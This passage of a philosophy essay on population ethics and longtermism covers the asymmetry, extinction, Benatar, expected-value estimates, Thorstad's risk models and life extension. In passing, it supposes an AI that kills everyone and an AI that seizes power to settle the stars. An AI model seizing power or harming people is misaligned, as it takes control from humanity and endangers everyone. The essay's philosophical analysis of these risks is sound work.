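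Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the asymmetry by treating our reasons to promote a person's well-being as conditional on that person's existing. Promises work in a similar way. I have a reason to keep the promises I make, but no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. I do have a reason not to make a promise that I know I will break. Likewise, nobody has to create people to make them happy, but it is wrong to create someone whose life is bound to go terribly. Pummer would presumably answer that a happy life is worth far more to the person who lives it than a kept promise is worth to anyone, and that we should care about that.

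The asymmetry may also imply, implausibly, that extinction would be better than a future in which almost everyone is happy. Suppose ten billion people will be born over the next century, 99 percent of them at level +80 and 1 percent at −80. On the total view, this is an enormous good. But if happy lives give us no reason to create them and miserable lives give us a reason not to, only the hundred million miserable people matter here, and they all count in favour of extinction. Caviola and colleagues note that some philosophers have drawn this conclusion and that others, including Frick, dispute it. A defender could say that happy lives can offset miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create people. That seems sensible, but it gives the happiness of possible people some weight, and the defender has to explain why it has that much weight and no more.

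Broome has pressed a simpler objection to neutrality about happy lives. Suppose a world without an extra child is exactly as good as one where the child exists with wellbeing at level 60, and exactly as good as one where the same child is at level 90. Then the two worlds with the child must be equally good. But they are not, because the child is better off at 90. Defenders usually reply that "neutral" means neither world is better and the two can't be compared exactly, as with a career in law and a career in music, rather than that they are equally good. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is greedy. When a plain harm comes with a big change in how many people will exist, the vagueness of the comparison can prevent the harm from making the outcome worse overall, so a defender may be unable to say even that killing everyone makes the world worse.

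Caviola and colleagues found that people on average think adding an extremely happy person makes the world better, although philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people are neutral about adding happy lives. In one study, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), they gave an average of 5.1 to adding one extremely happy person and 3.1 to adding one extremely unhappy person. These ratings are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, and a second study with 369 participants found the same symmetry. Caviola and colleagues also report a study by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15 percent of participants thought that a child's future suffering was relevant to a couple's decision whether to have the child but that the child's future happiness was not.

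These results are a problem for anyone who defends neutrality as common sense. They are less of a problem for Narveson or Frick, whose claims are about what we have reason to do. A person can think the world would be slightly better with another happy child in it and still think the couple have no duty to create one. Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, reports that one evaluator had only weak confidence in the main finding, because people's answers may depend on which options they are comparing. The other complained that the average of many different moral views may not be anyone's view.

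### Reasons that do not depend on adding happy lives

Suppose all adults freely decide not to have children. Machines look after them as they age, and the last person dies contentedly about a century later. Sidgwick thought that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, even though one person's celibacy is harmless. Narveson sees nothing to condemn if nobody alive objects or suffers. Several philosophers have looked for a middle position, in which we have reason to keep humanity going but no reason to create people just because they would be happy.

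Frick took this approach in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argued that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that a fitting response is to help sustain it. Someone who values tigers in this way wants the species to survive but does not want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, a lasting population of one billion would sustain humanity as well as one of ten billion, so this reason to sustain humanity does not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

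On Frick's view, there is a reason against the voluntary extinction even if everyone is happy with it, but it is less clear how strong that reason is. It would have to be weighed against people's freedom to decide whether to have children, and it would hardly justify forcing anyone to have them. Valuing something also may not require wanting it to continue. We value a symphony without wanting it to go on indefinitely, and perhaps human history would be no worse for being finite if it ended with dignity. Frick could answer that a symphony is complete when it ends, whereas humanity would be stopping in the middle.

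Scheffler's book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) starts from what people already care about. He thinks philosophers have relied too heavily on beneficence, the duty to do good, and offers four other kinds of reason to care about future generations. First, people have an interest in humanity's survival because, as his afterlife conjecture suggests, much of what they do would lose its point without it. Second, many people love humanity and want it to flourish. Third, they value particular things, such as languages, music and forms of friendship, and want them to last. Fourth, generations share a kind of reciprocity. Later people depend on us for their existence and the state of the world they inherit, and we depend on them because the prospect of their lives helps give value to ours.

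These reasons explain why most of us would be appalled by a worldwide decision to stop having children. Their implications for the people who make that decision are less clear. If these people still love humanity and value its traditions, they are giving up something they have strong reasons to keep. But if they have calmly lost these attachments and still find their lives worthwhile, the reasons that depend on those attachments seem to weaken. Scheffler could reply that humanity and its achievements are still worth valuing, even though these people no longer see it. That reply relies on the value of the things themselves, which brings him close to Frick's view.

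The dead may also have a claim. People suffered, fought and worked for later generations, and they left projects that no single generation could finish, such as a complete theory of the universe or the abolition of war. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong these people, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This is the clearest argument against voluntary extinction, since the living cannot consent on behalf of the dead.

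But like the example of Clara's burned notes, this argument works only if later events can wrong or harm people who have died. The dead also wanted many things that nobody should give them. For example, a king may have sacrificed a great deal so that his dynasty would rule for ever. And those who died for their grandchildren's freedom presumably wanted them to be free to make their most personal decisions, including whether to have children. The argument seems best suited to showing that the last generation would owe earlier generations serious thought before it stopped having children. It is less convincing as proof that each generation must produce another, especially since some generation will have to be the last.

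### Is extinction bad only in how it happens?

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects the idea that extinction wrongs the people who never get to exist. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to everyone by principles that no one could reasonably reject. She argues that people who never exist can't reject a principle, and that the loss of civilisation and knowledge does not by itself give anyone a complaint. But living people could object to extinction because it could kill them early, cause them pain or fill their last years with despair. She thinks extinction would not be wrong if it did none of these things to anyone against their will.

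Other writers say the same about badness. They hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it, and that the absence of humans afterwards adds nothing to its badness. They can still regard extinction as the worst possible catastrophe, because eight billion people might die in terror, without even the comfort that life would go on for others. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would do something monstrous. Killing everyone painlessly and without warning would be much less monstrous if death does not harm the person who dies, as Epicurus held, but not if it does, as the deprivation account implies.

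The dispute with Parfit could make a practical difference. Suppose a catastrophe is about to kill everyone, and there is time for only one plan. Building shelters would certainly save a million people, who would later repopulate the Earth. Trying to stop the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of saving all eight billion, and otherwise nobody survives. The second plan saves 80 million people on average, so someone who counts only the deaths should choose it, while Parfit would choose the shelters.

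Many people will be inclined to favor the shelters, which is some evidence that they care about more than the number of victims. The contractualist can accept this, because Finneron-Burns's argument is about wrongness, and an outcome can be sad, or worse than another, without wronging anyone. This inclination is a bigger problem for those who claim that the absence of people isn't even *bad*. They have to say that nothing is lost when, in Timmerman's example, a black hole swallows a planet where intelligent life was about to appear and flourish.

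The South African philosopher David Benatar goes further and thinks it would be better if there were no more people. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good for those who exist, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is there to miss it. If a child who would have had 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain is never born, the missing pain counts in favour of that outcome and the missing pleasure does not count against it. Existing therefore has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage. Benatar accepts that this would hold even for a life whose only pain was a pinprick.

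Few people can believe that a happy life containing a single pinprick of pain is worse than never existing, and there is good reason to doubt the premise that leads Benatar to this claim. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar answers that his premise explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. But Frick's conditional reasons explain the same judgements without implying that a happy child would have been better off unborn.

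Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out, in which people choose to have no children, and thinks only dying out is morally acceptable. He still worries that the last generation, growing old with no younger people around them, might live so miserably that creating some new people for their sake would be justified. The population would then shrink gradually, which he calls "phased extinction".

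## How much could the long-run future be worth, and can anyone now affect it?

If Benatar is right, the fewer people still to come, the better. If he is wrong, and a happy life adds something good to the world, the number of people who could still live matters a great deal, because it may be enormous. Longtermists build their argument on four premises:

1. People who live later count as much as people alive now.
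2. There could be very many of them.
3. Their lives could be good.
4. What people do today can change whether they live, or how well.

If all four claims are true, so is longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. It holds that in the most important decisions, the best options are those that are nearly best for the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, and what career a person chooses. They do not extend the claim to everyday choices such as a trip to the shops.

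### How many people there could be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives an early and influential estimate of how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

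The figure is far higher if computers can run conscious minds. Bostrom assumed that a civilisation could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster's 10¹³ stars could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lived for a century, a century's delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 percent of it, and so, on average, would one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never reaches that future. Realistic delays last years or decades, so a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Someone who counts only existing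 people has more reason to hurry, and Bostrom returned to that case in 2026.

Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's estimates for six possible futures. They count as "human" any descendants, including digital ones, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

| Future | How long it lasts | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
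| Earth only, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

These are estimates of how many lives each future could support, and the actual number could be lower. Richer societies tend to have fewer children, so the population could peak around 2100 and then shrink permanently. Nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious.

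Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number of future lives, an average that weights each possible future by its probability. The largest futures dominate this average. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives by itself. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also work with lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ to avoid relying on speculation about space.

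Even the lowest figure, 100 trillion lives, is over ten thousand times the number of people alive today. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives that figure from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts another billion years on Earth, at ten billion lives per century.

### What a small change in the odds is worth

Most effects of what people do fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that last once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity is most unlikely to evolve twice. The value of making it less likely is a product of three numbers:

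*gain = change in the probability of survival × number of future lives × average value of a life*

Suppose a good life counts as 1 and the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the lowest estimate. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point raises the probability of survival by 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶, which is as good as saving a million lives.

For comparison, charities that hand out mosquito nets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes, which would lower the risk by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. On the lowest estimate of future lives, $1 billion would do as much good as saving a billion lives, or 100 lives per $100. The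 table gives their results for this and other work, in lives per $100.

| Use of the money | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| NASA's past search for large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

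On the lowest estimate, AI safety is the only remaining work that does more good per dollar than bed nets, and it also has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard data on how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Their 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe looks cautious, since Hubinger's figure for the next decade alone is a hundred times as high. Their assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of catastrophes is harder to defend. It also dates from 2021, when only one major foundation focused on the problem and spent less than $30 million a year on it. Each extra dollar usually achieves less as a field receives more money.

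### Why a high risk can make safety worth less

It seems obvious that the likelier a catastrophe is, the more it is worth preventing. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

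*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 percent per century, this comes to only 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of human life.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of later ones, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and these add up to *v*/*r*. So the gain is:

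*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting the risk *r* by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether it falls from 20 to 18 percent or from 2 to 1.8 percent. When *r* is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the future saved is shorter in exactly the same proportion.

The result is worse for the pessimist if we consider removing a fixed amount of risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is fifty years of civilisation if the risk is 2 percent per century and five years if it is 20 percent. Bostrom valued the same reduction at over ten million years.

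Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth a hundred times as much. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk to 18 percent would still be worth only half a century at today's value. He also supposes that one act could cut the risk from 20 to 18 percent in *every* century. If the value of a century stayed constant, that would be worth about 0.56 of a century.

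Safety work can still be a good use of money. If AI accounts for half of a 20 percent risk, and $1 billion prevents 1 percent of AI catastrophes, the risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point. The gain is 0.001 × *v*/0.2 = 0.005*v*. With ten billion lives in a century, that is 50 million lives, or five per $100, two hundred times as many as the nets save. Thorstad accepts that some safety work might be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

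The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and then falls permanently to a much lower level, *r*₂. Cutting this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by *fr*, but survival is now worth *v*/*r*₂, so the gain is *frv*/*r*₂. If *f* is 0.1, *r* is 0.2 and *r*₂ is 0.0001, this comes to:

0.1 × 0.2 × *v*/0.0001 = 200*v*

That is two thousand times the 0.1*v* from the simple model. The gain shrinks quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher. The next table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk when the risk stays at 20 percent for one or more centuries before it falls. The one-century column comes from the formula above, and the others come from Thorstad.

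| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this period to end soon too weak. One is that humanity might become more united and so take more care. But a country with 5 percent of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's stake in survival, so a world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to act, and the risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty to end the time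 of perils.

A better argument comes from economics. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Settlements on Mars would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but would do little against an engineered plague that travellers could carry there, or a superintelligent AI.

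Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which he considers too large for his paper. Whether it could depends on whether the risk from AI recurs. Nuclear weapons pose a danger every year that they exist, but building superintelligence may be a risk that humanity faces only once. If people build AI systems that are far more capable than humans and reliably do what people intend, they may not have to take that risk again. The systems could also help prevent plagues and wars.

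This is possible but far from certain. Each new generation of AI systems could bring a new chance of disaster, and people could misuse obedient systems for as long as they have them. An AI strong enough to suppress every other danger could also keep a tyrant in power forever, so humanity might be safe but have a much less valuable future.

Still, longtermists do not need to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone might think there is a 5 percent chance that it falls to 0.01 percent after this century, and a 95 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 200*v* + 0.95 × 0.1*v*, or about 10*v*. Thorstad would have to show that such a fall is extremely unlikely to bring the value back near 0.1*v*, and his criticisms do not show that.

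Predicting that extinction risk will stay high is also bold. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity would have an 11 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in five billion of lasting ten thousand. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity very likely or very unlikely to survive a billion years. Anyone who agrees must think there is a fair chance that the risk will become tiny.

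But that is a demanding condition. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, the average risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Thorstad thinks leading models leave out important quantities and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk, according to a *Summary* of his later work on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk. He seems right that a longtermist's estimate should state how far the risk will fall, and when.

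### Acting without knowing the results

Even if the future is long, people may have no idea how to improve it. A trip to the shops can change who meets whom, and so who exists in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when one compares options. Work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and insisting that such work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed would be too pessimistic.

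Work on AI safety could backfire, though. Anthropic's staff may have made AI safer by joining the race that Coxon described, or they may mainly have sped up the race and so increased the danger. People can disagree about which happened even if they agree entirely about the value of the future.

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares this predicament to that of a hiker who has been carefully adjusting her course, then finds that the magnet in her compass has come loose. His example is nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. We should fund it because it could cure diseases, until we consider that it could also produce terrible weapons. If we hold back, less responsible people will develop it, so perhaps we should fund it after all. But if we are already ahead of them, more funding only brings the technology sooner and leaves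 less time to prepare. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think he has reached the last one.

The unintended effects of a longtermist's work may not cancel out. *On the Prospects of Longtermism* points out that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that medieval longtermists might have tried to spread Christianity by force, with no idea that science would matter more. They answer that people can only act on what they have reason to believe, and that those who feel too ignorant to act can pay for research or save the money for later. Longtermism would fail on these grounds only if there were nothing useful to do now and almost no chance of ever finding anything. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can ever help the far future, but it is less help to someone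 who must decide this year whether to take a job at an AI company.

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a large Oxford University Press collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, includes both supporters and critics. Its topics include how far anyone can predict and control the distant future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney suggest that the standard arguments support only a minimal version of longtermism, in which the far future is decisive in a few choices because of a few risks. They leave open whether it is also decisive in most other choices, and whether it would still be after the world had spent heavily on reducing those risks.

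### Small chances of vast benefits

Imagine you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires such gambles, however small the chance, whenever the prize is large enough.

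Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They reply that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that begins with a guaranteed good outcome. Each gamble is slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but offers a much larger prize, until the last offers an enormous prize at a tiny probability. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed outcome. To reject that conclusion, one has to say that at some step, no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

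The other reply is that the probabilities are not so small. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, though the risk of death is only about one in a million. On the figures above, a society that spent $1 billion on AI safety would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A donor who gave $10,000 would have a one in ten billion chance, so the objection is stronger against individuals than against governments. It is also stronger against someone who relies on a tiny chance that people fill the Milky Way than against someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone this century.

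### A future that might be bad

All these sums depend on the third number in the product, the average value of a life. If it is negative, preventing extinction does harm. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a future worth +100 and a 40 percent chance of a miserable one worth −200. The expected value is 60 − 80 = −20, so on these numbers an empty universe, worth 0, would be better.

The case for caring about the long run would still stand, because people could try to make the good future more likely. If they raised its probability from 60 to 70 percent, the expected value would rise by 30, from −20 to +10. Greaves and MacAskill think AI offers such opportunities. A dictator might use it to win control of the world, run an incorruptible police force and army, and hand power to a machine that shared his goals and never died. An AI that seized power for itself might settle the stars with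 a workforce of conscious AI systems, whose lives could go well or terribly. In both cases a vast population would exist whatever anyone did now, so the argument for improving their lives does not depend on whether it is good to add happy people. Some person-affecting views still count against that argument, because different choices would lead to different people existing.

The essays that make up MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, take this further. He argues that work on the quality of the future deserves about as much priority as work on survival. MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

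*value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing*

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, the future's expected value is 8 percent of that best case. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling Flourishing to 20 percent instead would raise it to 16 percent.

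These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters which factor is further from its maximum. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill says he expects Flourishing to have more room for improvement and fewer people working on it, though it is probably harder to influence. Thorstad's objection applies here too. A high risk of extinction in later centuries would lower the value of improving Flourishing, because any improvement would last only as long as humanity did.

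### Do people in the far future count for less?

A person can reject the argument's first premise by giving benefits less weight just because they come later. With such a *pure time preference* of 1 percent per year, one death today would matter as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Even a modest rate is enough to defeat strong longtermism. Few philosophers accept any such preference, though economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38 percent of economists who specialise in the subject thought the rate should be zero.

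Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* gives an example that makes pure time preference hard to believe. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on, without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason to buy a birthday present today for your partner to open "tomorrow". We can reasonably give remote benefits less weight because they may never arrive, but that is a judgement about probability, and it would no longer apply if we learned that humanity was sure to survive.

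Perhaps closeness between people matters. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so this generation might be entitled to care more about its near descendants than about people in a million years. Riedener thinks this discount is too small to make the far future unimportant. Our remotest descendants are at least as closely related to us as complete strangers are, and we should care a good deal about strangers. Helping a quadrillion living strangers would outweigh almost anything else.

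Riedener instead argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He assumes that lives in the distant future will differ from ours in ways we cannot imagine. He also assumes an objective-list theory of well-being that includes friendships and achievements.

His example of inauthenticity is Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne although she finds meditation tedious and would rather be a dancer. She devotes her life to something whose value she does not appreciate. People in a million years may love "schmusic", performances in which magnets move around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. We could not enjoy schmusic or appreciate its value, and we cannot even know that we are promoting it. At best we can want those people to have good lives, without knowing what a good life would be for them. We do know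 roughly what we are helping our contemporaries to get.

Riedener compares how much meaning a child's happiness adds to the lives of two biological parents. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, whom she brings up with great care. The daughter's happiness adds much more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects Djamila's character and choices. Someone who funds AI safety today and so helps a person flourish in a million years is even further removed from that person's happiness than Egan is from his daughter's, because many other people and accidents will have shaped that person's life.

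A longtermist can answer that there would be too many future people for this to matter. Even if we gave each far-future person only a hundred-thousandth of the weight we give a contemporary, 10²⁴ of them would count for as much as 10¹⁹ contemporaries. Riedener replies that no fixed discount captures the point. He argues that a life in which every choice served the remote future would be so cut off from what a person can value and influence that nobody has to live it, however many people are at stake. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

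Riedener's argument is weaker when the aim is to prevent suffering. We can know what is wrong with agony without understanding schmusic, and someone who works to prevent an everlasting tyranny knows what she is against. We can also sometimes want a life to go well without knowing what will make it good. A mother can want her newborn son to flourish without knowing whether he will love chess or football, though Riedener could answer that she at least knows what chess and football are.

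This argument does little to undermine the concern of the woman with the oaks, because Riedener uses "contemporaries" to mean anyone who lives within the next couple of hundred years, including the people who will walk in her wood. He also allows that someone might care authentically about the flourishing of humanity as a whole, much as Frick does, without adding up the lives in it. He doubts only that this concern could outweigh all nearer concerns.

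## When would the long-run future include people alive today?

Riedener assumes that everyone alive in the distant future will be a stranger to us. That is a safe assumption about people living a million years from now, but perhaps not about those living within the next thousand. If doctors learned to stop ageing, a woman who is thirty today might still be alive in 2500. She would have much the same interest in that century as people now have in their retirement.

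*Prudential Longtermism*, by Gustafsson and Kosonen, defines this idea precisely. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if our acts affect that person's expected well-being mainly through what happens more than a century from now. The argument does not assume that it is good to add happy people to the world. Even someone who cares only about himself would have a reason to want civilisation to survive, since he can't be alive in 2500 if there is nowhere left to live. Similarly, finm suggests in *finm's shortform*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, that someone who learned they had stopped ageing would probably try harder to avoid accidents, because they would have far more life to lose.

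Self-interest and longtermism would still only partly coincide. Bob needs the treatment within his own lifetime, while a longtermist can wait for later generations to develop it. Bob also gains nothing from the trillions of other people who might settle the galaxy. He can put off most of his planning, because he will find out within an ordinary lifespan whether doctors can treat ageing, but in the meantime he needs to stay alive, support the research and help prevent a catastrophe that would kill him.

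A person alive today would live into the far future only if several things went right:

1. She lives until the treatment exists.
2. Advanced AI does not kill everyone.
3. The treatment stops or reverses ageing, even in people who are already old.
4. She can get it.
5. Whoever is alive centuries later is still her, in the sense that gives her a reason to care.

### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

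People who never aged would still die of accidents, violence and some illnesses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. If the yearly chance of death *p* stays constant, people have an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* years left, or about 1/*p*, by the same sum that Thorstad uses for centuries of human survival. With *p* at 0.0007, the average is roughly 1,400 years. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, put the risk for Americans aged 20 at 0.0714 percent, which gives almost exactly 1,400.

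Individual lifespans would vary widely around this average. About 7 percent of people would die within the first century and half within 970 years, while 5 percent would live more than 4,200 years. The average also depends heavily on the age at which the risk of death is assumed to stay fixed, as these figures from the same American life table show.

| Age whose risk stays fixed | Yearly chance of death | Average years left |
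|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0098% | 10,200 |
| 20 | 0.0714% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 0.1269% | 790 |
| 50 | 0.3898% | 260 |

Gustafsson and Kosonen use the risk of death at age 30 from an earlier table and get an average of 770 years. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But neither figure includes the risk of catastrophes that kill everyone. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite a one-in-six estimate of the risk of human extinction over the next hundred years. If that risk recurred every century, it would add about 0.18 percentage points to the yearly chance of death and cut the average from 1,400 years to about 400. A person who hopes to live for a thousand years therefore needs the world to become much safer, as Thorstad says longtermists do.

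### What medicine can do so far

No treatment yet stops ageing in people. One ambitious approach is cellular reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state. Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Fully reprogramming cells inside the body could cause tumours, so the company Life Biosciences tries to reprogram them only partially, using three of the genes and leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer.

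Ledford's *World-first* (2026) reported in June that the first patient had received the treatment. 凤凰网's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, gives early results for three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors injected the treatment into the eye, and the patients took an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch on the genes. Two of the three showed early signs of better vision, and none reported serious side effects. The trial's safety committee then approved triple the dose for the next group.

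Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, and even if it improved a seventy-year-old man's sight, his heart would still be seventy years old. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) notes that scientists can already make skin cells young again in the laboratory, but that the next step is to do it in a living human body.

The evidence on AI-assisted medicine is similarly preliminary. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. Patients' results shifted towards a younger age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins. But this may have happened only because the drug treated their lung disease, which would not mean that it slows ageing in healthy people.

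These trials support the modest claim that researchers can now test treatments for ageing in people, but they are a poor guide to what much more capable AI could achieve. Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously, leading to cures for all diseases and therapies that restore youthful vigour to old people. But he thinks systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach many people.

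Even a successful treatment might come too late for today's adults. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention the gerontologist Eileen Crimmins's warning that people may need to receive it when very young.

Early access matters most to the old. Suppose the treatment takes five years to spread from the first patients to everyone else. At American death rates, about 26 percent of 80-year-olds would die in that time, but fewer than 1 percent of 30-year-olds. If the price or the patient's country caused a longer delay, this gap would widen.

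### Remaining the same person for centuries

A young woman alive today who lived to 1,400 might by then remember nothing of her first hundred years. Whether she has a selfish reason now to care about that old woman depends on what matters in survival. Many philosophers think it is psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories and other mental links. At 1,400 she would remember being 1,350, at 1,350 she would have remembered being 1,300, and so on back to today. If an unbroken chain is enough, the years near the end of that life count as fully the young woman's own.

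But perhaps what matters is how much of her present self survives. Suppose she keeps 99 percent of her psychology from each year to the next, and cares about each future year in proportion to what is left. Next year then counts as 0.99 of a year, the year after as 0.99², and so on. Even if she lived forever, her future would be worth only 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 full years to her now, of which 63 would fall within the next century. The time after that century would matter more to her than the century itself only if she kept more than 99.3 percent of her psychology each year.

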